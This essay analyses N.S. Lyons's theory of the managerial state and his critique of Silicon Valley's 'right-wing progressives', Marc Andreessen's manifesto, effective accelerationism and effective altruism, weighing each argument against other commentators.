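# N.S. Lyons on the tech right, Silicon Valley's move rightward and accelerationism

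## Before the tech right: Lyons's 2023 theory of the managerial state

N.S. Lyons is the pen name of Nathan Levine, a China analyst who wrote the Substack newsletter *The Upheaval* until June 2025. His best-known argument is that a class of professional managers governs both the Western democracies and China, whatever their constitutions say. From 2024 he applied this theory to the "tech right", the technology founders, investors and writers who have moved to the political right, most visibly since about 2022. Lyons counts them as allies of conservatives against the managers. He also calls them progressives, because he thinks they share the belief in progress and rational control that put the managers in charge. Whether the tech right is an alternative to rule by experts or a new version of it depends on what Lyons means by managerialism. He had explained the term by August 2023, two months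 before the investor Marc Andreessen published the manifesto that Lyons later criticised.

Lyons's newsletter, *The Upheaval*, had more than 51,000 subscribers. He listed his subjects as technological and cultural change, an "ideological revolution" in the West, the rise of China and the crisis of liberalism. China was his professional field. The sinologist Geremie Barmé, who has no sympathy for his politics, introduces him in China Heritage's *Ready Player One* as a former geopolitical analyst in Washington, once of the Asia Society in New York, who wrote on contemporary China "not without insight". N.S. Lyons is a pen name. He disclosed his real name on 6 June 2025, in a post in *The Upheaval* about an essay he had just published in the *New York Times* to explain the managerial regime to its liberal readers. A week later he suspended the newsletter to join the State Department, UnHerd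 reported.

### "The China Convergence"

The theory's main statement is "The China Convergence", an essay of more than 29,000 words that Lyons published in August 2023. It begins with the story of a new Cold War between democracy and autocracy, which he thinks is shallow. In an extract that UnHerd ran that month, Lyons (2023) grants that the rivalry between the United States and China is real, but says the two countries are becoming more alike on the most basic political questions, with China only "a bit further down the path". He calls the system they are both approaching managerialism. It rests on the belief that people with enough scientific technique can understand and control anything, including society and human beings, as they would a machine. The term also covers the class of professional managers behind this belief, who share an interest in large organisations and in hiring more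 managers. Much of the essay is about how the belief serves that class.

Lyons takes the idea of a managerial class from James Burnham, an American political writer and former Trotskyist. In *The Managerial Revolution*, Burnham (1941) rejected two predictions common at the time, that capitalism would last and that a workers' revolution would replace it with socialism. He thought capitalism was dying and that the people who ran production, such as operating executives and plant superintendents, would take power. According to the encyclopedia article *Managerial Class*, Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means had already described in 1932 how professional managers were taking power in big corporations away from the shareholders. Burnham extended the idea from the firm to the state. According to Tablet, he classed the Soviet Union, Nazi Germany and New Deal America as three variants of a single managerial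 regime, the same kind of claim Lyons makes about Washington and Beijing.

Lyons's managers differ somewhat from Burnham's. In the *New York Times* essay, which Beyond Labels' *What is the core ideology of populism in the US?* (2025) quotes at length, he says that industrial scale gave power to those cleverest at "mass organization, procedure and propaganda". The plant superintendent no longer appears. His examples in a 2024 review are college administrators, corporate HR managers and non-profit activists, who he says are not in the business of making or building anything. In a summary of Burnham that Lyons also quotes, George Orwell had included scientists and technicians. None of these lists makes clear where an engineer who founds a company belongs. Burnham would probably have looked at what the founder controls, whereas Lyons's 2024 examples suggest that anyone who builds things is on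 the opposite side from the managers.

### How managers multiply, and why they agree

That 2024 review, The Upheaval's *The Total State and the Twilight of American Democracy*, discusses a book by the columnist Auron MacIntyre and explains the mechanism most plainly. Industrial organisations grew too large and complex for their owners to run themselves, so they needed trained administrators. Lyons adds a political cause. Early American progressives wanted to take decisions out of politics and give them to neutral experts, who would govern by the "scientific management" first tried on factory assembly lines. He traces the idea to Woodrow Wilson, who as a professor in the 1880s held that administrative questions were not political and so should not be subject to political checks.

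Once in place, managers have a reason to make their organisation bigger, more complicated and less efficient, because each new complication calls for more managers. Each hire gives managers as a group more power, until they control the organisation instead of its nominal leaders. Lyons calls this the "managerial doom loop", a phrase that The American Conservative's *Lyons on the Managerial Regime* highlights. When an organisation has no room for more managers, they look for work outside it. Matters that families, churches and neighbours used to handle become problems for credentialed professionals, and each transfer creates salaried posts. Lyons explains corporate and university diversity programmes this way, describing them as a huge jobs scheme for the managerial class.

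Lyons argues this from incentives and gives no counts of managers in the review. The incentives are plausible, and familiar to many people who have worked in a large office, but they don't explain why the owners, donors or legislators who pay the salaries put up with it for a century.

Lyons insists that nobody directs the system. In his account, managers attend the same universities, where they pick up the same language and opinions and learn skills they can use in a consultancy, a ministry or a foundation. A manager's career therefore depends less on doing one job well than on their standing with the whole class, and the wrong opinions damage their prospects everywhere at once. He uses this to explain the coordination that other writers attribute to conspiracy. The Nazis needed a propaganda ministry and secret police to bring institutions into line, he writes, while in America "the invisible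 hand of managerial status-seeking" has done it unprompted. In a passage that Daniel Witt quotes in Salvo's *A Tyranny of Managers*, Lyons adds that any large enough group of managers, such as an HR department, can work as a "party cell" that watches and reports on everyone around it.

### The seven tenets

A class that lives by managing others will want to believe that others need managing. Witt's summary of "The China Convergence" gives seven tenets of the resulting ideology:

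- Technocratic scientism: science should engineer and control all human affairs.
- Utopianism: a perfect society is within reach if the right people manage it.
- Meliorism: no evil belongs permanently to human life, and every one of them is a problem awaiting a solution.
- Liberationism: old customs and ideas are a prison, and humanity has to get out of it.
- Hedonistic materialism: meeting people's material and psychological needs is enough to fulfil them completely.
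- Homogenizing cosmopolitan universalism: human beings are interchangeable, so one ideal system of management suits them all, and local custom only gets in its way.
- Abstraction and dematerialization: people should trade their attachment to real places and objects for a virtual or intellectual world, which the regime can manipulate more easily.

Part of this theory predates Lyons. According to The Blaze's *Making sense of the global managerial revolution*, the American conservative writer Samuel Francis argued that managers favour hedonistic and cosmopolitan identities because people who hold them are easier to reshape than people with a faith, a large family or a home town.

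Lyons treats the tenets as justifications for what the managerial class wants anyway. That may be true of many managers, but a convenient belief can still be true, and milder versions of several of the seven are hard to dispute. Smallpox, for example, was an ancient evil that turned out to have a solution. A person could also hold all seven tenets without working in a bureaucracy, even while owning a company outright and despising civil servants. Lyons's later quarrel with the technologists depends on that possibility.

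### Soft and hard regimes

Lyons sees differences between America and China today. He calls the Chinese regime "hard" because the state openly uses force to secure obedience, and the Western one "soft" because nominally private bodies secure much of it by shaping what people hear and what happens to them if they dissent. The creeds also differ in two respects, as Western managers promise pleasure and a borderless humanity, while Chinese managers ask for collective effort and individual sacrifice.

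Lyons expects China and the West to converge partly for historical reasons. The philosopher John Dewey, who did much to reshape American schooling, went to China on a long lecture tour in 1919, and a co-founder of the Chinese Communist Party thought he embodied the spirit of the anti-traditional movement there. Dewey's influence in both countries is weak evidence that they share a political system. Lyons's main argument is about failure. Managers justify their rule by their technical competence, but Lyons thinks they cannot deliver what they promise, because human beings are not machines. Each failure weakens their legitimacy. They know no remedy except more control, which adds complexity and causes more failures, so a soft regime hardens under strain. He dates the Western elite's panic to Donald Trump's first election in 2016.

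Lyons uses the township of Fengqiao, in Zhejiang province, to show where he thinks the managerial state leads. Elsewhere in 1960s China, Communist Party officials had to round up "reactionary elements". In Fengqiao the residents dealt with their neighbours themselves, and according to a report to Mao Zedong, the authorities had not needed to round up anyone. Mao recommended the town as a model, and Xi Jinping has revived the idea and combined it with digital surveillance. Lyons gives most attention to social credit, a scheme meant to score each person and company for trustworthiness, with better access to loans and travel for high scorers and public shaming for low ones. Because associating with low scorers can lower a person's own score, people have a motive to shun them, and the population polices itself. Lyons acknowledges that he is describing a design more than a finished system. His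 smaller example, already in operation, is the enforcement of jaywalking laws. He says that everyone jaywalked on his visits up to the mid-2010s, but that cameras now identify offenders, a billboard displays their faces, a fine goes to their bank, and nobody in the cities does it any more.

His Western example is "debanking", the closing of customers' accounts because of their opinions. In June 2023 the British bank Coutts closed the account of the politician Nigel Farage, and ten other banks then turned him down. Internal documents that Farage obtained showed that the bank considered his public views incompatible with its "position as an inclusive organisation". Lyons also cites the Canadian government's freezing of protesting truckers' accounts and a clause that PayPal tried to add to its terms, which would have let it take $2,500 from a user for spreading "misinformation". He argues that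 businesses drive off paying customers because no institution can stay neutral in a party-state, and a bank that kept the regime's enemies as clients would become an enemy too.

### Elections, courts and the trouble with refuting it

The bank in the Farage case later apologised, and some of its senior people resigned. Lyons reports this himself and calls it an exception to the rule. He may be right, but the theory is hard to test when a closed account counts as evidence for the regime and an apology forced by public anger doesn't count against it. Witt's retelling similarly cites a federal judge who called the government's dealings with social media companies "almost dystopian" as proof of how far control has gone, though a judge who says that is not working with the government. *Managerial Class* raises the possibility that managers lost ground after the Cold War as an older, harder capitalism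 revived. According to The American Conservative's reviewer, however, Lyons describes them as still advancing in those decades, with Reaganism among the things that disguised their advance.

Lyons replies in the 2024 review that checks and balances cannot work when the people in every major institution want the same things and reinterpret the rules to suit. He points to Trump's first term, when officials later admitted to "playing shell games" to keep the president from learning how many American troops were deployed and where. He also predicts that even if Trump won again, little would change in Washington unless he replaced civil servants on a large scale. Trump won, his administration targeted the civil service, and by June 2025 the federal government had shed 59,000 jobs, according to Labor Department figures cited by UnHerd. The prediction held up reasonably well. But the same events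 count against the review's claim that "there really isn't anyone in charge", elected politicians included, because a single election had put someone in charge.

Lyons made a slightly different argument in *Managerial Bureaucracy's Threat to Democracy and Humanity*, a speech he gave in Ottawa in May 2025. He said that democracy risks extinction because the authorities who run Western societies find its practice and spirit intolerable. This is easier to defend than the claim that democracy is already a façade, but it implies that elections can still hurt those authorities, who would otherwise have no reason to fear them.

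The comparison with China also has problems. *Scale Is Not a System*, an essay on learning from China that does not discuss Lyons, argues that governments can adopt the same instruments without becoming the same kind of order, because an order is defined by whether people can hold it to account and reverse what it does. It is hard to imagine a Chinese dissident getting the documents and apology that Farage got. China also seems to be moving away from the faceless administration that Lyons describes. *China's Age of Counterreform* traces how, over the past fifteen years, the party-state has been losing the partly institutionalised norms that had replaced erratic rule by one leader. The analyst Dan Wang, profiled in Michigan Public's *Lawyers vs. engineers* (2025), explains the two countries by the difference between their elites, lawyers in America and engineers in China, whereas Lyons sees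 one class with one outlook.

Readers who share his politics also have doubts. A commenter on the 2024 review, who claims to belong to the managerial elite, says that Lyons overrates its solidarity and that getting anything done there is like "herding cats". The reviewer in The American Conservative admires the essay but notes that Lyons closes with Orwell's bleak summary of Burnham without mentioning that Orwell was attacking Burnham. Orwell's main objection was that Burnham assumed whoever is winning will go on winning. The reviewer also identifies what seems to me the most serious internal problem.

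If complexity makes managerial systems break down, it should also stop them from achieving the total control that Lyons fears. Lyons can answer that a failing regime may do great harm as it collapses, but that is a different forecast from a "total techno-state".

Witt offers the best defence of the essay, valuing it as a way of looking at history and finding its general framework convincing whether or not America has gone as far as Lyons believes. Read that way, the theory loses much of its predictive power, but it is still quite useful for seeing what administrators in very different countries have in common and for explaining how institutions can lean the same way without a conspiracy.

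"The China Convergence" ends with a call to recover self-government and rise in "counter-revolution" against managerialism. Tree of Woe's *Managerialism* describes it as perhaps the most important Substack post of the year, but notes that it doesn't explain how to do this. The only obstacle to the managers that Lyons saw in America was middle-class populism. He placed technology companies on the managers' side, citing PayPal and GoFundMe for cutting off dissenters and Amazon for locking a customer out of his digitally controlled home after a driver said his doorbell had made a racist remark.

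## January 2024: why Lyons calls the tech right progressive

By the time Lyons put the technology companies on the managers' side in August 2023, some of the industry's best-known figures had begun attacking the managers. Elon Musk had bought Twitter in October 2022, which delighted conservatives who thought the platform suppressed them. In May of that year, a Twitter user calling himself Beff Jezos had announced "effective accelerationism", or e/acc, an online movement to develop technology, above all AI, as fast as possible. On 16 October 2023, the investor Marc Andreessen published a creed for people who held such views.

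Andreessen (2023) declares in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* that technology and markets are the source of nearly everything good. His list of enemies includes bureaucracy, central planning, "tech ethics" and the "know-it-all credentialed expert worldview". Lyons opposes some of the same things, and Andreessen names James Burnham among the manifesto's "patron saints".

Many journalists read the manifesto as a document of the reactionary right. In a *New York Times* column, Ezra Klein proposed the name "reactionary futurism" because Andreessen combined a reactionary's disgust with modern society and a futurist's hopes for the next one. New Savanna's *Ezra Klein on Andreesen's Reactionary Futurism* (2023) quotes the column at length. The political scientist Henry Farrell came closer to Lyons's later view in *The Religion of the Engineers; and Hayek Its True Prophet* (2023). He counted at least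 113 uses of "we believe" and called the manifesto a credo for "the Religion of Progress".

Lyons answered the journalists on 15 January 2024 in *The Rise of the Right-Wing Progressives*, published in The Upheaval. He said they had mislabelled Andreessen, who was a progressive, "just a right-wing one", and not a conservative or a reactionary.

### From growth to a duty to accelerate

Lyons first rebuilds the manifesto as a chain of beliefs. Everything good comes from growth, so growth is the highest good and the purpose of life. Growth is progress, and it can continue forever because human wants have no limit. Andreessen argues that only technology can sustain it, because rich countries are losing population and natural resources run short. Technology can solve any material problem and will eventually make everyone rich and everything cheap. Technology comes from intelligence, so intelligence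 is the chief human virtue, and machines that expand it would give us almost godlike powers. Accelerating progress is therefore a duty, because anyone who slows it deprives other people of its benefits. Andreessen calls deaths that AI would have prevented if it had not been delayed "a form of murder".

Lyons partly supplies the first step in this chain himself. Andreessen writes that everything good is "downstream of growth", which makes growth the cause of good things but not their purpose. He also says abundance leaves people freer to choose how to live. Still, the manifesto's section "The Meaning of Life" is mostly about material abundance, so Lyons's reading isn't unfair.

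Lyons then gives three arguments about what the manifesto is not. He says it isn't conservative, because someone who expects the future to be better than the past in every way has no reason to conserve anything. It shows no prudence or respect for inheritance, and it denounces the idea of precaution. He adds that it contains "not a word about religion", which is wrong, though a conservative might have preferred silence to what it does say. Andreessen says that abundance makes room for religion, and he praises markets for diverting people who would otherwise start a religion.

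Andreessen does claim one conservative idea, the economist Thomas Sowell's "Constrained Vision," which he explains as taking people as they are and letting them make their own choices. Lyons thinks this contradicts everything else in the text. People inside the industry have drawn a similar conclusion about its enthusiasts for progress. *Rewriting the Californian Ideology*, a 2025 American Affairs essay sympathetic to tech, recounts a discussion among funders, writers and academics on the eve of the 2024 election. Its account places the "progress" movement in Sowell's opposite category, the unconstrained vision.

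Lyons doesn't think the manifesto is reactionary either. A reactionary believes that people were nobler in the past and wants to restore what made them so, which historically meant a rightful king and a true religion. Andreessen cites several "neo-reactionary" writers, who would replace democracy with a sort of chief executive-king, but Lyons thinks most of them care more about the progress a new regime would release than about lost virtue.

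This argument is weaker than the first, because the manifesto does tell a story of decline. In that story, people rightly glorified technology for centuries until a six-decade "demoralization campaign" turned them against it. Klein's label fits that story reasonably well. Third Bit (2026), which lists the political theorist Corey Robin's *The Reactionary Mind* among its sources, argues that such people needn't be nostalgic at all, because what they want to restore is a hierarchy with themselves at the top. If that is enough to make someone a reactionary, Lyons's distinction mostly disappears. His usage is more helpful for predicting what people will ask for, though, since those who want to restore throne and altar will soon disagree about spending with those who want to build a city on Mars.

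The last argument concerns Friedrich Nietzsche. Andreessen quotes him on the "Last Man", a contented creature who has given up striving, and calls for strength and aggression instead. Lyons, like the neo-reactionary writer Curtis Yarvin, argues that vigorous people became Last Men through their own technology, because hardship makes people strong and technology removes it. He thinks total abundance would make people like the passengers in the film *WALL-E*, who lie in floating chairs while robots serve them and make their decisions. The blogger Malcolm Pollack agrees in *Right, And Wrong*, and adds that technology weakens the mind too. When he drives by satellite navigation, he arrives without knowing where he is.

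Andreessen partly answers this. He opposes a universal basic income because it would turn people into "zoo animals to be farmed by the state", and he expects technology to create more work for them. So he too thinks idleness ruins people, and his vision depends on people still having useful things to do once intelligence is nearly free. Lyons has found a tension, but he offers little evidence that comfort has weakened anyone, and the ambitious founders he is writing about come from some of the most comfortable societies in history.

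### Hierarchy and progress

Lyons separates two questions that American politics usually treats as one. He says the left and right disagree about equality. The left puts it first, while the right values hierarchy, by which he means being willing to say that A is better than B and to rank them accordingly. Hierarchy in this sense includes meritocracy, which ranks people by talent, as well as kings and nobles. Lyons thinks even science is arguably right-wing, because a scientist can't treat all claims as equal. He explains the right's preference for order and borders in the same way. Progressives and conservatives, on the other hand, disagree about whether to keep replacing what people have inherited or to preserve it, so someone can accept hierarchy and still want everything to change.

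*A New Fusionism*, an early 2025 First Things essay whose religious author adopts Lyons's terms, gives the example of Heliospect, a company that tests embryos so that parents can select for traits such as intelligence. The essay objects that this destroys human beings and separates sex from reproduction. A critic in the *Guardian* objected that it encourages people to think of some genes as superior. The conservative and the egalitarian reject the same product for unrelated reasons, while a right-wing progressive sees no problem with it.

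The scheme wasn't new. In *Understanding the Tech Right* (2023), the political writer Richard Hanania had described the group as combining the right's acceptance of inequality with the left's openness to change. Pollack, writing the day after Lyons, praised him for restating that the two axes are "orthogonal", but traced the distinction to a 2013 post that divided neo-reactionaries into religious, ethnic and technological branches. Lyons did more than Hanania or Pollack to show conservatives why the distinction mattered.

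Lyons's idea of hierarchy is probably too broad. If ranking claims by their truth were right-wing, most university physics departments would be on the right. David Broockman, Greg Ferenstein and Neil Malhotra surveyed technology founders and executives in 2017. According to American Affairs, the founders were nearly twice as likely as the public to think that all change is good in the long run. They also favoured higher taxes on the rich, universal health care and more spending on the poor. These answers suggest that, as a group, they were plainly progressives in Lyons's sense, but that many of them were on the left by his test of equality.

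Musk, whom Lyons calls the most famous right-wing progressive in the world, is an easier case. Lyons says Musk bought Twitter to protect free speech, not to help conservatives. In this account, Musk values free speech because a society needs it to produce knowledge and innovation, and he needs innovation to settle humanity on other planets. Lyons says Musk has stated this flattering motive "quite clearly" but doesn't quote him. Hanania has better evidence for the label, which is that Musk disagreed with his biggest fans on some subjects. Musk supported legal immigration and euthanasia for adults, and seemed to avoid taking a position on abortion.

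The two axes also explain why right-wing progressives oppose "woke" politics. Lyons says conservatives hate it as an attack on the family and the moral order, while right-wing progressives think it holds back progress by rewarding the wrong people, getting in the way of science and wasting money. Hanania goes further and says that if religious fundamentalists ran American institutions, the tech right would be fighting them and might count as left-wing. Conservatives and right-wing progressives do agree about crime and disorder, which many technologists had seen for themselves in San Francisco.

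### Why he is not quite a libertarian

Lyons says right-wing progressives differ from libertarians in what they think the state is for, though people often confuse the two because right-wing progressives also like free markets and deregulation. A libertarian wants a small state because it leaves people free. A right-wing progressive thinks the state, and civilisation itself, exists to produce as much progress as possible, and judges any form of government by that result. He supports low taxes and light regulation if they work best, but he would support an enlightened authoritarian who did better, and will accept a king if progress requires one. Lyons had noticed that such people barely hid their admiration for China until its Covid lockdowns and slowing economy put them off. Some of them then turned to Nayib Bukele, the president of El Salvador, who had cut the murder rate by harsh methods.

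There is good evidence for the milder half of Lyons's claim, that the tech right is not committed to small government. In the 2017 survey, only 24 percent of the tech elite wanted a hands-off government, compared with 44 percent of Democrats and 63 percent of Republicans. Hanania thinks the tech right is largely libertarian, but he also notes that it makes exceptions for spending on science and for strict policing. There is less evidence that it would accept a king, at least in Andreessen's manifesto, which provoked the essay. Andreessen calls authoritarianism an enemy, says central planning is bound to fail, and credits technologically strong liberal democracies with protecting liberty and peace. Lyons seems to have based the claim that the tech right is indifferent to the form of government on the neo-reactionaries Andreessen cites and on people Lyons knows.

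It also fits badly with "dynamist", a term he borrows from Virginia Postrel. Her 1998 book *The Future and Its Enemies* divides politics between "dynamists", who welcome an open-ended future of experiment and invention, and "stasists", who don't. It begins with a 1995 television debate in which the left-wing activist Jeremy Rifkin and the right-wing commentator Pat Buchanan, booked as opponents, found that they agreed about the dangers of the new economy. Lyons says right-wing progressives are Postrel's dynamists and see stasists as backward-looking brutes who hate change.

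That describes only half of Postrel's stasists, the reactionaries, who want stability. The other half are technocrats, who want control and promise to direct progress through a central plan. An enlightened authoritarian who maximised progress would be one of them. According to Le Québécois Libre's (2013) summary of Postrel, dynamists believe in spontaneous order and the limits of centralised knowledge, so they couldn't back such a ruler merely because he got results. Lyons's single category therefore includes people whom Postrel puts on opposite sides. Andreessen's passages on markets fit the dynamist view, but someone who envies Chinese bridge-building may not be a dynamist. Postrel shared the manifesto with her own readers, but she says in *The Future Two Perspectives* that she considered objecting to one of its patron saints, the Italian Futurist Filippo Marinetti, who wanted to destroy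 museums and praised war for its own sake.

### Why Silicon Valley moved

Lyons is better at classifying these people than at explaining why they moved right when they did. If they had always believed in progress, something else must have changed around 2022.

Hanania argues that the difference begins with temperament, because bureaucratic institutions such as universities attract conformists while starting a company attracts nonconformists. In his account, the founders stayed out of politics until progressive ideas about race and sex took over the institutions around them, the press turned on their industry, and California kept its Covid restrictions too long. This explains the timing, though it relies heavily on Hanania's impressions of people he likes. He concedes that most donations from tech employees still went to Democrats.

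Nadia Asparouhova's *Tech Strikes Back* (The New Atlantis, 2024), a sympathetic account of accelerationism, is mainly about morale in the tech industry. After 2016 the public blamed the industry for everything from rising rents to Trump's election, and many of its workers became ashamed of it. Jezos, whom *Forbes* identified in December 2023 as Guillaume Verdon, had worked on machine learning at a large technology company and left in disgust. He said that e/acc began among talented engineers "crushed by top-down bureaucracy", and that he wanted an ideology in which builders were the heroes. His account strongly supports Lyons's criticism of managers. But Asparouhova also cites an informal Twitter poll that found accelerationists split about evenly between left and right, which complicates Lyons's claim that they are largely right-wing.

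The writer Jasmine Sun quotes Lyons's definition at jasmi.news and calls his essay "very thorough". She treats the tech right as one faction of a wider "progress coalition", which also includes "American dynamists" and "abundance liberals", who want government to build more housing and clean energy. Many in these other factions probably voted for Kamala Harris in 2024. The coalition's members agree on little besides faster innovation. Sun's account suggests that Lyons's second axis is the more useful one for describing Silicon Valley, and that the word "right" fits only a minority there. According to American Affairs, there probably wasn't much of a shift. The founders in the 2017 survey voted for Democrats but already disliked unions and regulation, and 82 percent thought it was too hard to fire people.

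Others attribute the move rightward to self-interest. Benjamin Teitelbaum (2024), in *Neither Left nor Right but Tech*, quotes Pete Buttigieg, then transportation secretary, as saying in 2024 that very rich men had backed the party that does good things for very rich men. The *New York Times* traced Andreessen's change of side to President Biden's proposed minimum income tax on billionaires, according to the *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* entry on Kris Yotam's wiki. Lyons himself remarks that a venture capitalist earns money from change.

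The best of these explanations comes from the left. John Ganz, in Unpopular Front's *Big Tech's Class War Politics*, argues that a group of tech entrepreneurs is fighting a class war against educated salaried professionals. Musk's Twitter was the model for getting rid of the managerial layer, replacing people with AI where possible, and giving the owner control of what appears. Lyons and Ganz describe almost the same conflict, although their sympathies differ. Lyons's theory never explained why owners would put up with their managers indefinitely, and Ganz fills that gap by arguing that some owners stopped doing so.

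Interest and belief are hard to separate, because someone who thinks technology is the source of everything good will naturally think that taxing technologists is bad for everyone. In jasmi.news' *the china model (ft. tianyu fang)*, Sun describes her later theory, which combines material interests, coalitions and dispositions. Andreessen called it "very thoughtful". Material interests probably explain the timing better than belief does, since the faith in progress predated the tax proposal and the Biden administration's antitrust policy. They are less useful for explaining why Andreessen wrote a statement of his beliefs when he could have lobbied instead.

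### Thiel, Musk and Andreessen

The label fits Andreessen best, because Lyons drew it largely from his manifesto. Musk shares Andreessen's faith in progress and impatience with egalitarians. But Andreessen argues in the manifesto that slowing AI lets people die, and in March 2023 Musk signed an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause work on systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months.

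Peter Thiel, the PayPal co-founder who supported Trump in 2016, is the most awkward case. In *How liberals lost tech*, McGillis (2026) distinguishes him from Andreessen, whom regulation and antitrust policy pushed to the right. McGillis argues that Thiel's hostility to established institutions is sincere and much older, and that for technologists like him populism is "the whole point". Thiel does want progress, and he complained in 2014 that Silicon Valley suffered from "indefinite optimism", a confidence that the future would be better without any plan for making it so. But while Andreessen gives the assurance that "the water is warm", Thiel's circle, according to Teitelbaum, also discusses technology in terms of the Antichrist and the apocalypse, and tells stories in which technologists can be demons as well as saviours.

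Liberties' *Our Straussian Techocracy* (2026) does attribute one worldview to all three men, the conviction that their superior judgement lets them see through conventional thought. They do seem to share this belief about hierarchy. They differ more on progress. Andreessen expects markets to produce it if no one interferes, while Thiel thinks it has stalled for lack of people with a definite plan.

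## Early 2024: artificial intelligence and the charge of technocracy

Later in his January 2024 essay, when he turns to artificial intelligence, Lyons accuses right-wing progressives, with some qualifications, of something like technocracy, the belief that superior knowledge gives some people the right to rule the rest. This is a separate claim from calling Andreessen and Musk progressives, and he has less evidence for it.

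### Obeying a cleverer machine

Lyons thinks right-wing progressives care too much about intelligence. Many of them, he writes in The Upheaval, came out of the Rationalist movement, an online circle of the 2000s and 2010s whose members tried to reason without bias and to settle questions with data. He says they learned there to assume that good policies, and even good people, come from reason and that reason comes from intellect, so humanity's problems come from stupidity. He connects this with their interest in IQ and, in "a fair number" of cases, in eugenics, which the American Progressives of the early twentieth century also embraced. He doesn't name any of the modern enthusiasts.

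His argument about AI builds on this. With its unstated assumption filled in, it goes roughly as follows:

1. Some beings rank above others, and the lower should defer to the higher.
2. Intelligence is the proper measure of rank.
3. A machine could become more intelligent than any human being.
4. That machine would rank above us, and we should obey it.
5. At the extreme, we should worship it and help it to replace us.

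Lyons presents this as what their beliefs lead to, and he says only that "some" right-wing progressives hold a philosophy as anti-human as anything on the left.

Andreessen accepts less of this view than Lyons suggests. He calls intelligence "the ultimate engine of progress" and expects an "intelligence takeoff", but he values intelligence for what it produces and insists that "all the machines work for us". In a June 2023 essay that Wladawsky-Berger (2023) quotes, he describes AI as mathematics and code, "owned by people, used by people, controlled by people". AI of that kind does not rank above people, however clever it is. Andreessen also follows the economist Friedrich Hayek in holding that the knowledge needed to run an economy is scattered among millions of buyers and sellers, and that nobody at the centre can collect it. This gives him a reason not to obey even the cleverest mind available.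 He does concede that it is "undoubtedly true" that machines remove choice by making decisions for us, though he argues that abundance more than makes up for it. People could gradually come to defer to machines in that way without ever believing that they ought to.

The founders of e/acc, Jezos and bayeslord (2022), went further in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, declaring "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and life". They expect intelligence to move into non-biological forms so it can spread to the stars, and predict that people will one day look back on human-centred views of intelligence as we look back on geocentrism. Andreessen put these two pseudonymous writers at the top of his list of patron saints.

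They do accept something close to replacement, but they argue for it from physics, not from a ranking of minds. In their account, living things capture energy and use it up, the universe favours arrangements of matter that do this well, and intelligence helps. They call this tendency "the will of the universe" and want to go along with it. The philosopher Émile Torres, a critic of the movement, objects in Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia* that this confuses what is with what ought to be. A reader of the notes made the same objection by imagining a doctor who won't treat a woman's cancer because her body contains nutrients that younger organisms could use.

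Jezos and bayeslord also reject obedience. They argue that top-down control of a society fails even when the controller can see everything, and they prefer competition among many firms and institutions. A single machine that everyone obeyed would be the kind of controller they oppose. Lyons thinks deference to machines ends in their replacing us, whereas the founders of e/acc think machines may succeed us without anyone having obeyed them.

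Their readers disagree about how literally to take this. Palladium's *Make Yourself Human Again* (2023) describes the aim of e/acc as speeding up "the replacement and extinction of humanity by machines". A contributor to *based beff jezos and the accelerationists*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, calls it a smear to say that such people would accept a murderous AI. Verdon and his colleagues have also argued for population growth and spreading humanity beyond the Earth. I think Lyons is right that some accelerationists regard the human species as dispensable, but mostly wrong about their reasons.

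His argument is stronger in a more modest form, without the worship. A meritocrat believes that decisions should go to whoever makes them best. If a machine makes them better than a person, meritocracy offers no reason to leave them to the person. The reason has to come from another principle, such as the idea that people are entitled to govern themselves even when they do it badly. Andreessen's emphasis on ownership settles who controls the machine, but not how much the owner should let it decide. This difficulty isn't peculiar to the tech right, since a left-wing health minister would also face it.

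### Effective altruism and effective accelerationism

Lyons says that many influential right-wing progressives started out in effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and calculation to do the most good. He says they left when its leaders came to fear that AI could destroy humanity and wanted to regulate it for the sake of trillions of future people. Those who left championed unrestrained development for the sake of the same future people, and many of them took up the name e/acc. He concludes that the two camps' beliefs "remain nearly identical". Both want progress guided by reason and judge actions by their results. He says they differ only because the mostly left-wing EAs want egalitarian policies, such as priority for "safety" and "inclusion" in AI, while the mostly right-wing accelerationists are content with however the gains are distributed.

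Critics with quite different politics also see the two movements as similar. Torres writes in Truthdig that on a map of ideologies five feet across, they would be about an inch apart. Both want civilisation to grow as large as possible and spread through space, and Verdon himself has said that they "align on quite a few things". In *Effective obfuscation*, published in Citation Needed, Molly White treats them as two versions of the same self-flattering creed.

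Torres disagrees with Lyons about what separates accelerationists from longtermists, the EAs who give most weight to the far future, and has the better argument. The main disagreement between the two groups is over whether advanced AI could kill everyone. Verdon puts the probability at "zero or near zero", while many longtermists think a badly designed system would do it by default. This factual disagreement leads to opposite policies even among people who want exactly the same future. Someone who believes the longtermists will want governments to slow or stop the most advanced research, while someone who believes Verdon will regard any such delay as pure loss.

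"Safety" in the EA sense means preventing a catastrophe that would kill rich and poor alike, so it has little to do with equality. The people who work on bias and exploitation mostly belong to a separate field, AI ethics, which Torres considers far removed from both movements. Lyons seems to have conflated the two concerns because both lead to calls for regulation. His history of the split, in which EA's leaders turned against AI because they thought it might destroy humanity, is more accurate than the explanation he draws from it a paragraph later.

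The two camps also disagree about who should be in charge, which should interest Lyons more than it does. Longtermists want government experts to play a large part in making AI safe. Jezos and bayeslord attack "technocratic control" and contrast their philosophy with "anti-AGI factions of EA". AGI is artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most of what a human mind can. By the standard of Lyons's 2023 essay, the longtermists look considerably more managerial than Jezos and bayeslord.

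Musk's views are especially hard to explain by a love of equality. He had signed the March 2023 pause letter, and in August 2024 he said that California should probably pass SB 1047, a bill to make developers of the largest AI models take precautions against catastrophic harm. Andreessen's firm opposed the bill. Truthdig also quotes Musk calling longtermism "a close match for my philosophy". A simpler explanation is that Musk wants to settle other planets and fears that AI could kill everyone first.

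Even so, Musk is not a consistent advocate of caution, since he announced his own AI company, xAI, in the same year that he signed the letter. He can still be a right-wing progressive, because someone devoted to progress might want to regulate a technology that could end it. But the label is then not much use for predicting someone's position on AI policy, since it fits both Musk and Andreessen, who took opposite sides on the best-known AI bill of 2024.

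### The N.I.C.E. and the planners

Lyons uses C.S. Lewis's novel *That Hideous Strength* (1945) to make the charge of technocracy. In the novel, the National Institute of Coordinated Experiments, or N.I.C.E., sets out to free humanity from nature by science. Lyons finds a "striking similarity" between many right-wing progressives and the intellectuals and industrialists of the N.I.C.E., who think their superior minds entitle them to rule and reshape everyone else. He quotes Frost, a member of the N.I.C.E., who says that the mass of humanity is no longer necessary: "The human race is to become all technocracy."

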